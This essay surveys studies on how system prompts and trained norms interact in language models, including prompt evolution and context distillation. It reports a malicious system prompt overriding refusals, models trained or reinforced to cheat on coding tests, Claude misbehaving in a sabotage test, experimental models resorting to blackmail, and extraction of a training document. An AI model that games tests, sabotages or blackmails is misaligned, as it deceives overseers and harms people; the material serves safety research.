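Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether direct orders in a system prompt override training. The small model Qwen3-4B normally refused every harmful request in their test, but accepted 76.1% of them under a malicious system prompt. They then trained a copy to accept all such requests. A system prompt demanding refusal cut that copy's acceptance rate to 26.2%. Written instructions overrode trained behaviour in about three quarters of cases in each direction.

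A developer would prefer a norm that makes a model resist harmful instructions but still follow good ones. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, report some success at this. They rewarded a model for beneficial traits in several fields, and it became harder to steer toward harm than a comparable model without this training, though prompts could still steer it toward beneficial behaviour. This comparison doesn't show whether training works better than a written rule.

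### Norms that appear only under some prompts

A norm trained into a model under one system prompt may not appear under another. Zhao and colleagues trained two small models in four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user, and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They chose goblins because OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors in a nerdy persona and then found goblins appearing in unrelated conversations. For each model and habit, they trained a separate copy under each of 15 system prompts, for a total of 120 copies, and tested every copy under the other prompts.

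They define the narrowness of a habit as

Δ = B(training prompt) − average of B(other prompts)

where B is how strongly the model shows the habit. When they trained the goblin habit under a "playful mentor" prompt, for example, Δ was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit mostly stayed with that prompt. Under "You are a helpful assistant", it was only 16.6 points in Qwen3-4B.

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how close the training prompt is to the model's default persona, meaning how it behaves without a system prompt. Before any training, they measured the distance between the network's average activations under each prompt and under no prompt. The greater the distance, the narrower the trained habit was, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer could use this distance to guess before training whether a norm will spread, though the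 correlation varied between habits.

If a company trains "ask before deleting" into an agent whose prompt describes an eccentric database expert, the rule might therefore disappear when a successor gets an ordinary prompt. Claude's behavior also depends on context. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a sabotage test when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own.

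Earlier training in a lineage can change how far a new norm spreads. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to flatter users under other prompts. The flattery was less confined to those prompts, with its narrowness falling from 20.7 to 7.4 points, even though the two habits are unrelated.

Unwanted habits can also spread to other prompts. Reinforcement learning under a programming prompt made Qwen3-4B cheat on 49.8% of coding problems, and the model cheated on 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. Adding a penalty for changes in the model's behaviour under the default prompt reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, while accuracy still improved.

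### Reading and amending a trained norm

To change a trained norm, a developer has to revise the written version, generate new answers, train the model again, and then test whether it still follows the old norm. A new edition of Anthropic's constitution, which the company calls a living document, doesn't change the Claude models that Anthropic has already trained.

People can sometimes recover part of the text from the model. In his blog post *Claude's new constitution*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. Reciting the text doesn't prove that a model follows it, although Kutasov and colleagues found that experimental models that recalled the constitution better also tended to resort to blackmail less.

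A developer who keeps the text can also use it to train a network of a different design, which couldn't load the old weights. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits by how readily each of their three models adopted them. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after all three were trained on the "loving" constitution.

### Evolving prompts while training weights

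A system can also improve text and weights together without moving one into the other. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, evolve a population of system prompts during reinforcement learning. Each round works as follows:

1. The program picks three prompts from the population, favouring those with high or uncertain ratings.
2. The model tries ten problems, five times under each prompt.
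3. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to make the better attempts under each prompt more likely.
4. The program ranks the three prompts by their results and updates their ratings, as in a chess tournament.
5. A fixed copy of the original model compares successes with failures under the best prompt and edits that prompt, with at most two changes per problem.
6. In about a fifth of rounds, it also combines useful parts of several prompts.

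The program uses rankings because the weights change every round, so scores from early and later rounds can't be compared. The table gives success rates for DeepSeek-v3.1 on three mathematics tests and for gpt-oss-120b in answering questions with a search engine.

| Test | Untrained | Prompts alone | Weights alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 48.6% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| HMMT 2025 | 39.3% | 48.6% | 50.0% | 52.7% |
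| BeyondAIME | 36.5% | 40.0% | 38.8% | 45.1% |
| Search | – | 34.0% | 44.2% | 48.6% |

The combined method made three times as many attempts per problem as weight training alone. With the same number of attempts, weight training still trailed, reaching 50.5% on HMMT and 39.2% on BeyondAIME. Evolving the prompts first and training the weights afterwards gave 58.1% on AIME, which suggests that prompt evolution and weight training help each other during training. Most of these figures come from single runs, but three runs on BeyondAIME averaged 44.8% and differed little.

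Zhang and colleagues suggest that prompts hold knowledge that a model can put into words, while weights hold skills that it can't. They present this as an intuition and did not measure it. Keeping some of the knowledge as text let people find mistakes in it. For example, one evolved prompt presented a lower bound as an exact formula, an error that a person could correct by editing the prompt. The experiments did not include norms of conduct, so they don't show whether a safety rule would benefit from the same division between prompt and weights.

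### Is this genetic assimilation?

After context distillation, an agent follows a norm without the text it used to need in its context. Conrad Waddington found a similar outcome in fruit flies in the 1950s. He exposed pupae to heat, which made some of them grow wings without the usual cross-veins, then bred from those flies and repeated the treatment in each generation. After a dozen or so generations, some flies grew such wings without any heat. Waddington used the term genetic assimilation for this change, in which a trait that had needed an outside trigger develops without one.

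The mechanism is different, though. The flies already varied in how readily they responded to heat, and selection brought together the genes that made the response easier. Like the Baldwin effect, this requires a varied population but no inheritance of acquired characteristics. Context distillation needs only one network and changes its weights directly toward the prompted behaviour. A closer parallel would be to produce many variants of a model, keep those that follow the written norm most readily, and repeat until some follow it without the text.

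A written norm also describes the conduct it is meant to produce, whereas heat contains no description of a wing. A model can therefore misinterpret the norm. If it does, distillation trains the misinterpretation into the weights.

The outcomes don't fully match either. Waddington's flies grew the new wings under ordinary conditions, but a distilled norm may appear only under prompts similar to the one used in training. If a model had fully assimilated a text, putting it back in the prompt should make no difference, but in experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues, doing so often lowered accuracy.

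The models that Zhang and colleagues trained have not assimilated their prompts, because they still need them to perform at their best. To find principles that a model no longer needs in writing, the paper proposes deleting one from the prompt and checking whether the prompt's rating falls. If it doesn't, a developer could move that principle into the weights by context distillation and shorten the prompt.
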